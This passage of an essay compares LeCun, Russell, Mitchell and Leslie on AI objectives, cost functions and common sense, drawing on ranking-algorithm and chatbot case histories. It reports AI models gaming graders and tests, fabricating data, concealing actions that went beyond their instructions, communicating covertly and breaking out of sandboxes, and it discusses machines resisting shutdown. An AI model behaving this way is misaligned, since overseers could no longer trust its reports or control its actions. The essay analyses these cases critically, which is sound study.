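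The score adds a task cost, which measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, to guardrail costs, which apply to every predicted state along the way. The guardrail costs are LeCun's version of the safeguard terms he had defended on Facebook. If the predicted states are s₁ to s_T, the machine searches for the actions that minimise C(s_T) + G(s₁) + … + G(s_T), where C is the task cost and G the guardrail cost.

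One of LeCun's favourite guardrails forbids a robot to swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a robot has to carry the knife across a kitchen. The short way takes five seconds and passes a child, and the long way takes nine. If the task cost is one point per second and the guardrail adds 100 points for any predicted state with the knife close to a person, the short way scores 105 and the long way 9. The robot takes the long way without having tried the short one or needing training on kitchens with children in them.

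LeCun contrasts this with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents. Their makers shape their behaviour by fine-tuning (further training on examples of good and bad answers), which he thinks can never cover every prompt. His slides calculate that if each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and 500 tokens, that is less than 1%. The calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, and its conclusion has not held up, since language models now write long, correct mathematical proofs. His point about safety doesn't depend on the calculation. Fine-tuning makes bad behaviour less likely, whereas a guardrail checks each plan before the machine acts on it, though this only helps if the guardrail describes the right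 thing.

A machine of LeCun's type still minimises a cost that it treats as known, which is how Russell defines the standard model. In one respect the design is stricter than the machines Russell had criticised. LeCun divides the cost module into a trainable critic and an intrinsic cost. The critic learns to predict future costs, and culture, norms and other people can influence the machine through it. The intrinsic cost holds the basic drives, and the 2022 paper requires that neither learning nor "external modifications" can change it. In 2019 LeCun had relied on people's ability to rewrite an objective whenever it went wrong, but his 2022 design prevents them from rewriting its most important part.

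The two positions can be reconciled. LeCun says he would fix the intrinsic cost to stop the machine from drifting into bad behaviour. The critic and the task would stay adjustable, and the manufacturer could presumably still build a new version with different drives. But people could then correct the errors that matter most, those in the basic drives, only by replacing the machine, which Russell's coffee robot had a reason to resist.

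LeCun and Russell agree more on method than their quarrel suggests. Russell had advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective on people. In his slides, LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning almost entirely and using it only when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. He also allows for uncertainty with a world model that can predict several possible outcomes, so the machine can plan for the average case or the worst one.

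However, this uncertainty, like the caution Bengio recommended in 2019, is about what will happen, not about what people want. A household robot clearing a table with a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on it could correctly predict that the pieces will end up in their box. If tidiness lowers the cost and no guardrail covers jigsaws, the robot has nothing to be unsure of and puts them away. Russell's robot could predict the same outcome but give some weight to the possibility that its owner would hate it, so it would have a reason to ask. LeCun wants assistants that understand their users' preferences, but in his design those preferences would have to enter through the task or the critic, and the planner would then treat them as settled.

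Small working planners of this type already exist, and their cost functions cause problems. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tests one that moves an agent through a simple simulated environment. The planner imagines 300 candidate sequences of actions, refines them 30 times, and scores each by the distance between the predicted final state and a picture of the goal, with both reduced to lists of 192 numbers. The main conclusion is that this score limits the planner, because the world model holds information that the planner can't use with this score. This is only one toy environment, but the result fits Russell's diagnosis better than LeCun's hopes, since better predictions would not change how the planner scores outcomes.

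Other researchers train a model to score plans instead of writing the scoring rule by hand. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) describes a critic that learns to give a low cost to plans that make progress and a high cost to irrelevant or misleading ones. The planner then searches for the plan with the lowest cost, which again raises Bengio's 2019 worry about learned judges.

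### What would go into the guardrails

Steve Byrnes, who researches the motivations of brain-like AI, made the most thorough criticism of the design. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that such an AI might be controllable, but only after someone solves a hard problem that LeCun covers in a few sentences. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with a liking for human company and praise and a dislike of human pain.

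Byrnes argues that the first three lead to the instrumental subgoals that Russell warned about. If hunger means a low battery, a robot has a reason to secure its own power supply when it predicts that its owners might not recharge it. It could do this by sweet-talking them, for example. The designers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks a machine may need curiosity to learn at all.

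He then considers how engineers might build the friendly drives, and this is the stronger half of his criticism. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each scene for human joy, company, praise and pain. Engineers could train a neural network on the ratings, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. A machine could then earn an excellent score by strapping people into beds with a permanent morphine drip, since delirious people might thank it all day. It might also make films with odd textures that raise the frozen network's score.

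A frozen cost module has another problem if its input is the world model's internal representations instead of raw video. Those representations change as the world model learns, so the module may come to measure something other than what engineers designed it to measure.

LeCun's whole answer to Russell depends on the cost module, which he describes in less detail than the parts that make the machine capable. One could reply that his is a vision paper, in which every component is a sketch. Byrnes anticipates this reply and compares the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that postpones the question of how the species will feel about people. The comparison is loaded, but Byrnes is right that this question should not be left for later.

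In August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he named empathy and submission to humans as the essential guardrails, supported by many simple lower-level rules. The Decoder quotes some of these rules, including the one about the knife and "Don't run people over."

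Submission to humans would close the gap that Zador's forcefield exposed in 2019, because a robot that puts itself beyond anyone's reach isn't submitting. But submission is far harder to turn into a number than the distance between a knife and a child. LeCun hasn't published a definition that would settle, for example, whether a robot submits when it talks its owner out of switching it off.

### Leaky sandboxes

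LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which develops world models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he said he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in every domain, and that even when research assistants are cleverer than scientists, the scientists "will still be their boss".

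By the autumn of 2026 LeCun had some awkward events to explain. In July OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun gave his explanation to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview that Fortune published on 1 October. He told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the text the phrase refers to the recent incidents with rogue agents.

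He called those incidents "totally preventable". The agents were supposed to run in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what a program can reach, but he said "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. The criticism is fair, and others share it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible, and an OpenAI safety researcher had just named the labs' weak grasp of security as a main reason AI might do great harm. LeCun also called the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk, "super toxic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

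In the interview, LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He meant that the machines had not rebelled. Russell has never claimed that machines rebel. Since 2014 he has warned about agents that do exactly what somebody asked, by a route nobody would have allowed. A sandbox also protects differently from a guardrail. A machine whose objective contained a working guardrail against break-ins would have stayed out of Hugging Face even with the sandbox open, so the explanation implies that these agents had no such guardrail.

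LeCun would agree, since this is his complaint about language models. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he attributed recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms to the firms' lack of security expertise and to flawed sandboxes. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, says he argued that clever prompts can get around the models' restrictions and that fine-tuning alone can't fully constrain them. Objective-driven systems would check safety constraints before acting. He conceded that they would not be simple to build. He expected defenders to gain the advantage in the long run because they have more resources and can share what they learn.

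LeCun sounded more relaxed about present systems when he spoke to another Korean reporter. In 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he says that companies can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, that an AI takeover is science fiction, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He argues that AI advances gradually and in many separate areas, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight. He also argues that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity because, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces what people already know.

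That exception is large, because a program needs software skills to get out of a sandbox. By LeCun's account, companies are giving difficult tasks to agents that nobody can fully constrain, while the design that would constrain them is still being developed, partly at his own company. The agents' limits reassure him, but someone who accepted his account of their architecture and thought them more capable than he does would have good reason to worry.

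### Facebook's three formulas

History matters as much as design in judging whether people notice and correct a bad objective in time. In 2019, LeCun and Russell each cited Facebook as evidence for his own side, and documents that former employee Frances Haugen released in 2021 show much of what happened inside the company.

For years Facebook's feed rewarded clicks, and publishers learned to write headlines that withheld the one fact a reader wanted. In August 2014 the company announced that it would demote such posts. It had surveyed its users, who 80% of the time preferred headlines that told them enough to decide whether to click. The episode largely fits LeCun's account of how bad objectives get corrected, because Facebook found the fault itself by asking users, although it took years to act.

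The company then gave more weight to how long people spent reading linked articles and, from June 2015, how long they lingered on a post. People watched more videos passively. On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would instead favour posts that started conversations between friends and family, and he warned investors that people would spend less time on the site. Within weeks he reported that time spent had fallen by about 50 million hours a day. The change shows that a company can correct an objective even when people use its product less as a result. But the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, from Haugen's documents, that staff had also been alarmed by a fall in comments and posts during 2017.

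The new formula gave a post points for the responses the system expected it to attract. According to the Journal, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. People comment at length when they are angry. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents, and one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

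The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes from 2017. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. That autumn LeCun was citing the new formula on Facebook as proof that the company had corrected itself. Engineers lowered the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

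This fault lasted about three years. Facebook's own staff found it, and the final repair changed one number. Most of the delay was in deciding what to do. The Journal described an internal memo of April 2020 in which Zuckerberg resisted extending a related fix if it would materially reduce interaction. As LeCun would point out, the ranking software did nothing to prevent the change. But Facebook had now twice replaced a wrong objective with another that went wrong in a way its designers hadn't intended, and the third lasted as long as it did because the company liked the number it produced. The episode favours Russell's view that objectives are hard to write down, and LeCun's view that a machine won't stop people from changing them.

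The harm is harder to measure than either man assumed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later showed that, during the experiment, Facebook had made emergency changes that reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed, which was the one used for comparison. A fault like this can continue for years while good researchers disagree about how bad it is.

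Measures of how well a problem has been corrected can also mislead. As evidence of progress against hate speech, Dawid and LeCun say that around 40% of hateful content came down before users saw it in 2018, and 95.6% in early 2022. Facebook's figure is actually the share of removed posts that the company found before anyone reported them. The technology had improved, but the figure leaves out hateful posts that nobody removed, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech was left. In Haugen's documents, Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company was acting on posts responsible for only 3–5% of hate speech views.

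Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025), including Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell on the Berkeley papers, ran a controlled comparison on Twitter in February 2023. For each of several hundred users, they collected the posts Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the most recent posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about both. Among political posts, the algorithm's choices expressed more anger and more hostility to the other side, and they left users feeling worse about their opponents. Users did not prefer these posts. The study took place nearly nine years after Facebook had learned from its own survey that what people click on can differ from what they prefer.

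Twitter's formula even had safeguard terms. The weights that the company published that April were 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report of abuse, each multiplied by its predicted probability. A post with a 3% chance of drawing a reply and a 0.1% chance of drawing a report gains 0.405 points and loses 0.369, so the formula still promotes it. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. That reduced the anger, but it tended to show people more posts from their own side. Because they had tested this better objective, they could at least see its fault in advance.

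### Five days of flattery

OpenAI corrected a bad objective much faster in the spring of 2025, which gives LeCun a strong example. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The fault lasted roughly five days, and OpenAI's staff and the public found it at about the same time.

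OpenAI's account of the cause, published on 2 May, is less comforting. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The addition looked sensible, but together with other changes it weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The checks before release were also misleading. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Mrinank Sharma, had shown in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so training on their ratings can produce flattery. The measure OpenAI relied on was therefore bound to count some of the flattery as an improvement.

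In this case the speed of correction supports LeCun, but the cause of the problem supports Russell. The correction was quick because the flattery was ridiculous and anybody could post a screenshot of it. Milder flattery would have passed the same tests and might still be there. Users also don't always welcome a correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

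### When correction fails

A fault lasts until people notice it, agree to change it and carry out the change. OpenAI needed days to do this because the damage came one conversation at a time, but some systems do harm much faster. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing new software set the American broker Knight Capital trading wildly. Its engineers knew within minutes that something was wrong, but they made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. LeCun answers that AI improves gradually, which gives people time to learn from weaker systems. That helps only if companies also release each new version gradually, and OpenAI's update reached all of ChatGPT's users in two days.

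Correction also fails when the fault stays hidden during tests. From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. On the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy only because they drove the cars with portable instruments on board. People designed that deception, so it isn't evidence that a machine would invent one, but it shows how long a fault can last when tests don't trigger it. LeCun's design would in principle help, because a planner has to predict the results of its actions before it acts, and inspectors could check those predictions if they had a way to read them. In the toy planner of 2026, a predicted state is a list of 192 numbers in a representation the network learned.

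In the cases of the last decade, the system's owner most often seems to gain from the fault. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eleven leading AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a flattering model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less willing to make up after a quarrel. A company that tracks satisfaction and return visits would conclude that the model was doing well.

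LeCun has an answer to this in principle. In 2019 he described law as the way societies correct companies' objectives, and his claim in Seoul about jets was conditional on proper safety standards. But Facebook kept giving the angry face extra weight for more than a year after its researchers had confirmed the effects, and no law required the company to act on their findings or even publish them.

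## Mitchell and Leslie: a truly intelligent machine would have common sense

LeCun accepts that people will give machines bad objectives, but he expects people to notice and correct the mistakes. In critical reviews of *Human Compatible* from October 2019, Melanie Mitchell and David Leslie object to an earlier step in Russell's argument, the idea of a machine that could outwit humanity yet would pursue its goal foolishly. Mitchell thinks no such machine could exist, because any system with that much general intelligence would also have common sense.

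### The reviews

Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, responded in the New York Times on 31 October, about three weeks after the newspaper had published an essay by Russell. *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* discusses one of his examples, in which a climate control system is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides that the best way is to reduce the human population to zero. Such a system would have to outperform people at everything, including the "general wisdom and social skills" that Bostrom counts as part of superintelligence, while keeping a computer's speed and precision. Mitchell finds it odd that a machine with all these abilities would lack common sense.

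Mitchell sees human intelligence as a tightly integrated system. People can't easily separate their reasoning from their emotions, desires and sense of self, and she thinks a generally intelligent machine couldn't either. Nobody could "insert" an objective into it. Its goals would develop with the rest of its intelligence, through life in human society and culture, and its common sense, values and social judgment would restrain how it pursued them. She suspects that even the biases and moods that look like defects help make human intelligence general, though she admits, "I can't prove it."

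Mitchell shows how unreliable intuition is here with a question from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, "Will a thinking computer be able to add fast?" Hofstadter answered, "perhaps not". A person's neurons carry out elaborate calculations all day, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill, because the conscious mind has no access to them. A thinking machine might likewise have fast arithmetic circuits in its hardware that its thinking can't access.

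Language models seem to have largely borne out Hofstadter's prediction. They run on chips that perform trillions of operations a second, yet for years they made mistakes when multiplying long numbers. But a model can now write a short program, run it and read the result, much as a person uses a calculator. The barrier Hofstadter described is real, but it gives little protection, because a machine that can use ordinary software regains the computer's speed.

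Mitchell also wrote that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", though her main argument doesn't depend on this estimate. It looks far too long now that AI systems solve open problems in mathematics and write professional software, even if they still fall short of what she means by general intelligence.

Leslie, who works on the ethics of AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for Nature. Book Marks, a site that grades book reviews, lists his review as a pan, although he calls the book "a major stride in AI studies" and admires its account of how people already misuse AI. In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, Leslie (2019) complains that Russell says too little about good uses, such as detecting disease and helping after disasters. He mainly objects to Russell's idea of intelligence, which he calls "dizzyingly inconsistent". Russell defines an intelligent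 agent as one whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Leslie thinks this reduces intelligence to finding means to given ends, and Russell himself nearly concedes that there is more to it. The definition leaves out the question of which purposes are worth having, whereas Leslie thinks intelligence demands constant self-criticism.

Leslie is scornful of Russell's disaster scenarios. In one, a household robot roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. In another, a medical system gives everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and in a third, a machine suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic. "One struggles to identify any intelligence here," he writes.

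Leslie has a point about the everyday sense of "intelligent", since nobody would call a cook who roasted the cat bright. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on that word, because a machine that is merely effective at reaching its objective could still cook the cat. Russell also objects to how the standard model uses the definition Leslie attacks. His book argues that engineers should stop treating it as a design goal and instead judge machines by how well they achieve people's objectives.

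### Understanding and caring

The common-sense objection has two parts: a generally intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions, and it would care. Caring here means only that the machine's knowledge of people's wishes determines what it does, so it requires no feelings.

Mitchell describes the fear as one of machines that misinterpret human desires, but Russell's climate system doesn't have to misinterpret them. It could know that people would rather live, and it would need that knowledge to predict that they would try to stop it. Similarly, a good tax adviser's understanding of what a law was for helps him find the transaction that defeats its purpose.

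Russell had already answered a version of the objection in his book. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society to reach its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine might well be aware of those problems but would have no reason to do anything about the ones that concern things people left out of its objective.

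Russell and Mitchell debated in public in February 2021. According to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, he spoke for the motion that the pursuit of true AI is among the gravest threats to humanity's survival, and Mitchell spoke against it. According to *stuart russell and melanie mitchell on munk debates*, a listener's account on LessWrong, she said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman. Russell answered that powerful systems could pursue harmful goals as readily as beneficial ones, and that people would find it very hard to write down what they mean by "good" in a single objective.

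The listener concluded that Russell and Mitchell were using the same word for different things. Russell meant the power to steer the future towards a wide range of goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful and friendly. That explains much of the debate, but Mitchell also makes a factual claim, that nothing could gain the general power Russell describes without also acquiring human common sense. A commenter on the same post pointed out a weakness in this claim. A machine might understand the difference between what people say and what they mean, and still not revise its own goals accordingly.

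Bostrom gave Russell's position its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a machine could have almost any ultimate goal, however clever or stupid it is. Russell agrees, giving the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce, so someone could accept it and still expect most clever machines to be decent.

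*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that lead researchers to overestimate their progress. The last is the belief that intelligence sits entirely in the brain, separate from the body, the emotions and social life. Mitchell says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests "pure rationality" can exist apart from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's objectives.

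The evidence from humans supports Mitchell more than her critics tend to allow. In 1994 the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, whose intelligence-test scores stayed high after a brain tumour and the operation to remove it had damaged his frontal lobes. Elliot felt little emotion and could no longer run his life. He dithered over trivial choices and lost his savings in bad ventures. So people seem to need emotion for practical judgment, as Mitchell says. But Elliot also shows that some mental abilities can survive the loss of others, and all such evidence comes from evolved brains, so machines may not have the same needs. Mitchell's own conclusion is more cautious than her 2019 essay, since she says only that it's "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated.

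If Mitchell is right that the attributes of general intelligence can't be separated, a machine with common sense would also have another attribute on her list, "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy". It would then have its own reasons to object to being switched off, whereas Russell's coffee robot objects only because it could no longer fetch the coffee.

Her remark about inserting goals has the same awkward consequence. In her 2022 Quanta Magazine essay *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell repeats that a generally intelligent system would develop its goals through its "social and cultural upbringing". Many people who worry about AI agree that nobody knows how to insert a goal into an advanced system, and they find this more alarming than Russell's story, where engineers can at least choose the objective, even though they choose badly. If goals develop through upbringing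 instead, anyone who wants a safe machine has to control that upbringing.

The essay also gives an example of the modest half of Russell's diagnosis. A programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting the furniture rewarded it for speed and punished it whenever its front bumper touched something. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper on its back.

### What the models know and what they do

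That vacuum cleaner could not tell what its owner wanted. Current language models usually can, so researchers can study whether a system understands what people want separately from whether it cares. A chatbot asked for a dinner menu for a friend who keeps kosher will leave out pork and won't put cream sauce on beef, without being told. In 2022 Mitchell still regarded getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts as the most important open problem in AI. Language models have moved quickly toward the understanding she said general intelligence would require.

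*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence on whether a machine that understands what people want will also do it. The paper is by METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and it reports that models raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. In one case o3, an OpenAI model, was asked to write a fast program. It planned to take the correct answer from the grading software and interfere with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this fitted the user's intention, and it said no each time.

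The word "understand" deserves some suspicion here. Mitchell's 2021 paper revives a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976 about programmers who label a piece of code UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believe the label. McDermott advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. METR's finding still holds when o3 is described without mental vocabulary. When METR asked what the user wanted, o3 gave the right answer, but its plan went against that answer.

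METR also tried different instructions on another task, with 20 runs for each wording. o3 planned to game the scoring in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended, 80% when told "Please do not cheat," and 70% when told that researchers would use the result against Alzheimer's disease. A gap of ten points is only two runs, so the instructions made little difference either way.

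o3 behaved worse on these tasks than on most. Across a larger set of tasks, METR caught it gaming 0.7% of runs. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of research tasks, or about 30%, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there. On some tasks it also maintained that the user wanted what it did, so misunderstanding explains part of the problem. METR says a model might also mistake the test for a game in which odd solutions are welcome. But people who did the same tasks had a financial stake in their scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way, though they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

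In a July 2025 column for Science, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, Mitchell describes a colleague who asked Anthropic's model Claude to collect some data from a website. Claude returned beautifully formatted results that it had made up. When he asked why, it apologised and explained that it should never have passed off invented data as genuine, so it had the right standard available but hadn't applied it.

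If good values came with intelligence, more capable models should cheat less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such a pattern in tests of hacking skill that limited what the model could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers models from 2026, reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time and that the rate of attempts showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how each company trains them. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, and the model kept trying until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems. Some models considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway.

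AISI's results are less uniform than METR's ten answers out of ten. When AISI asked models about what they had done, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as permitted. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect honest misunderstanding. A model might also be defending itself after the fact, and the two are not easy to tell apart with these tests.

Other studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Two found that more capable models generally cheated more, each with one company's models as an exception, and another found the reverse. MIRI has no motive to play the problem down, so its verdict of "mixed" carries some weight. That verdict is evidence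 against both the expectation that capability will solve the problem by itself and the claim that it must make the problem worse.

Rogero's clearest example of the difference between understanding and caring is an experiment by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research. They trained o3 further to give it beliefs about what users and developers preferred and about what the grading program would reward, then looked at cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's reward, and this tendency increased during its training.

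Outside the laboratory, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its instructions and took some step to conceal it. The list can't show how common such behavior is, because METR chose the cases it found most interesting and had to rely on what companies disclosed. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so anyone who had checked could have caught them.

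### Goals that come from a culture

Language models make Mitchell's objection stronger than it was when she raised it in 2019. They learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, and then from people's judgments about which answers were better, without anyone writing an objective in which human life outranks carbon dioxide. A chatbot asked how to restore the preindustrial atmosphere will discuss carbon prices and reforestation, and will mention that some policies would hurt the poor. Richard Mallah worried in 2019 that there were too many caveats for anyone to write each one into an objective, but the models learned most of them without anyone writing a list. This is much closer to goals that develop inside a culture than to Russell's picture of a machine maximizing a single number.

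An experiment by Anthropic, which Rogero also describes, shows how closely conduct and values can be linked in such a system. A model that learned to game its programming tests in training also became more inclined to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to do those things. Later training on human feedback improved its behaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable worked better. It still gamed them, but showed much less of the other bad behaviour.

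Rogero says that researchers don't yet understand why this works. One plausible explanation is that people who cheat in human writing also tend to lie, so a model that learns to cheat learns their other traits too. A model with permission isn't cheating, so it doesn't learn those traits. If that explanation is right, Mitchell is right that a system trained on human culture acquires its values together, but those values can be bad because human culture includes many examples of dishonest people.

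The evidence also suggests which kind of training produces models that understand what people want without caring about it. METR points out that its tests are more like the settings in which companies train models by trial and error against an automatic score than like the training in which people teach them to follow instructions. Rogero reports a similar link between trial-and-error training and gamed tests. So human writing seems to give models an understanding of what people want and some inclination to go along with it, and rewarding them for a score seems to weaken the inclination but not the understanding. That would count against Mitchell's view and give fairly good support to Russell, who has always objected to optimising a fixed measure. The evidence doesn't show that a model trained this way ends up with the score as its goal, only that its behaviour shifts in that direction.

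Mitchell herself doesn't defend her objection this way, because she doesn't think language models have had the upbringing she had in mind. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she says that they have no body, no conception of themselves and "no self-generated desires or motivations". People are curious and care about the consequences of what they do, whereas a model learns by predicting the next word. She sees proof of this difference in the models' uneven abilities. She cites a study by Apple researchers in which models that could solve school arithmetic problems did much worse when a problem included the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were rather small. Companies have since replaced the models in that study, but newer ones still fail where a person of similar skill wouldn't.

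This unevenness is hard to reconcile with what Mitchell wrote in 2019, when she doubted that a machine could be superhuman in many respects and "strangely mechanical" in others. By 2026 she was describing systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and stumble over simple questions. In the philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI will probably continue to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, even within a single field. Mitchell could reply that such a system isn't generally intelligent. That would save her claim but make it less reassuring, since a program can do harm without general intelligence if, for instance, it is good at breaking into computers and less good at judging when it shouldn't.

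The essay is also sympathetic to scholars who regard AI as a cultural technology like writing, the library or the market, which gives people access to what others have worked out. Mitchell thinks the picture of an agent that might "go rogue" leads governments towards harsher rules, such as limits on the computing power companies may use for training, when the rules for medical devices or cars might be a better guide. The comparison with a library suits a chatbot that answers questions, but it is harder to apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them, because a library doesn't act on its own.

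Leslie ended his review by saying the real control problem lies in "reining in the triumphalist creators" of autonomous systems, and the events before that break-in support his case better than his remarks about the cat do. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first passing messages to one another and later using an administrator's powers. The company found out only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the access, repaired the flaws and carried on training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they got out onto the internet.

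## The view that the problem is real but not urgent, and how many researchers hold it

Mitchell and Leslie doubted that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity and still pursue its goal so foolishly. Many researchers instead accept that a very capable machine with a badly written objective would be dangerous, but see little reason to work on the problem now because they think such machines are a long way off or that other problems should come first.

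### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep learning group and the online course company Coursera. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, he compared fear of evil superintelligent machines to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He didn't call such machines impossible, but he thought the danger was distant. Nobody had landed on Mars, so he couldn't see how anyone could do useful work on crowding there, and he thought the same was true of work on the dangers of superintelligence.

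Russell replied in *Human Compatible*, and IEEE Spectrum published the reply in October 2019 in an extract titled *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, since nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. Russell thinks a closer comparison is a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without asking what people will breathe there.

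The asteroid analogy addresses Ng's claim about distance but not his claim about useful work. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, so engineers could design a way to deflect it decades before impact. In 2015 nobody knew what a superhuman machine would look like, so years of work might have gone into making the wrong kind of machine safe.

Some early work did prove useful, however. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, trained simulated robots by asking people to choose the better of two short clips of the robots' behaviour, so nobody had to write a reward function. Five years later OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The method didn't solve Russell's problem, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

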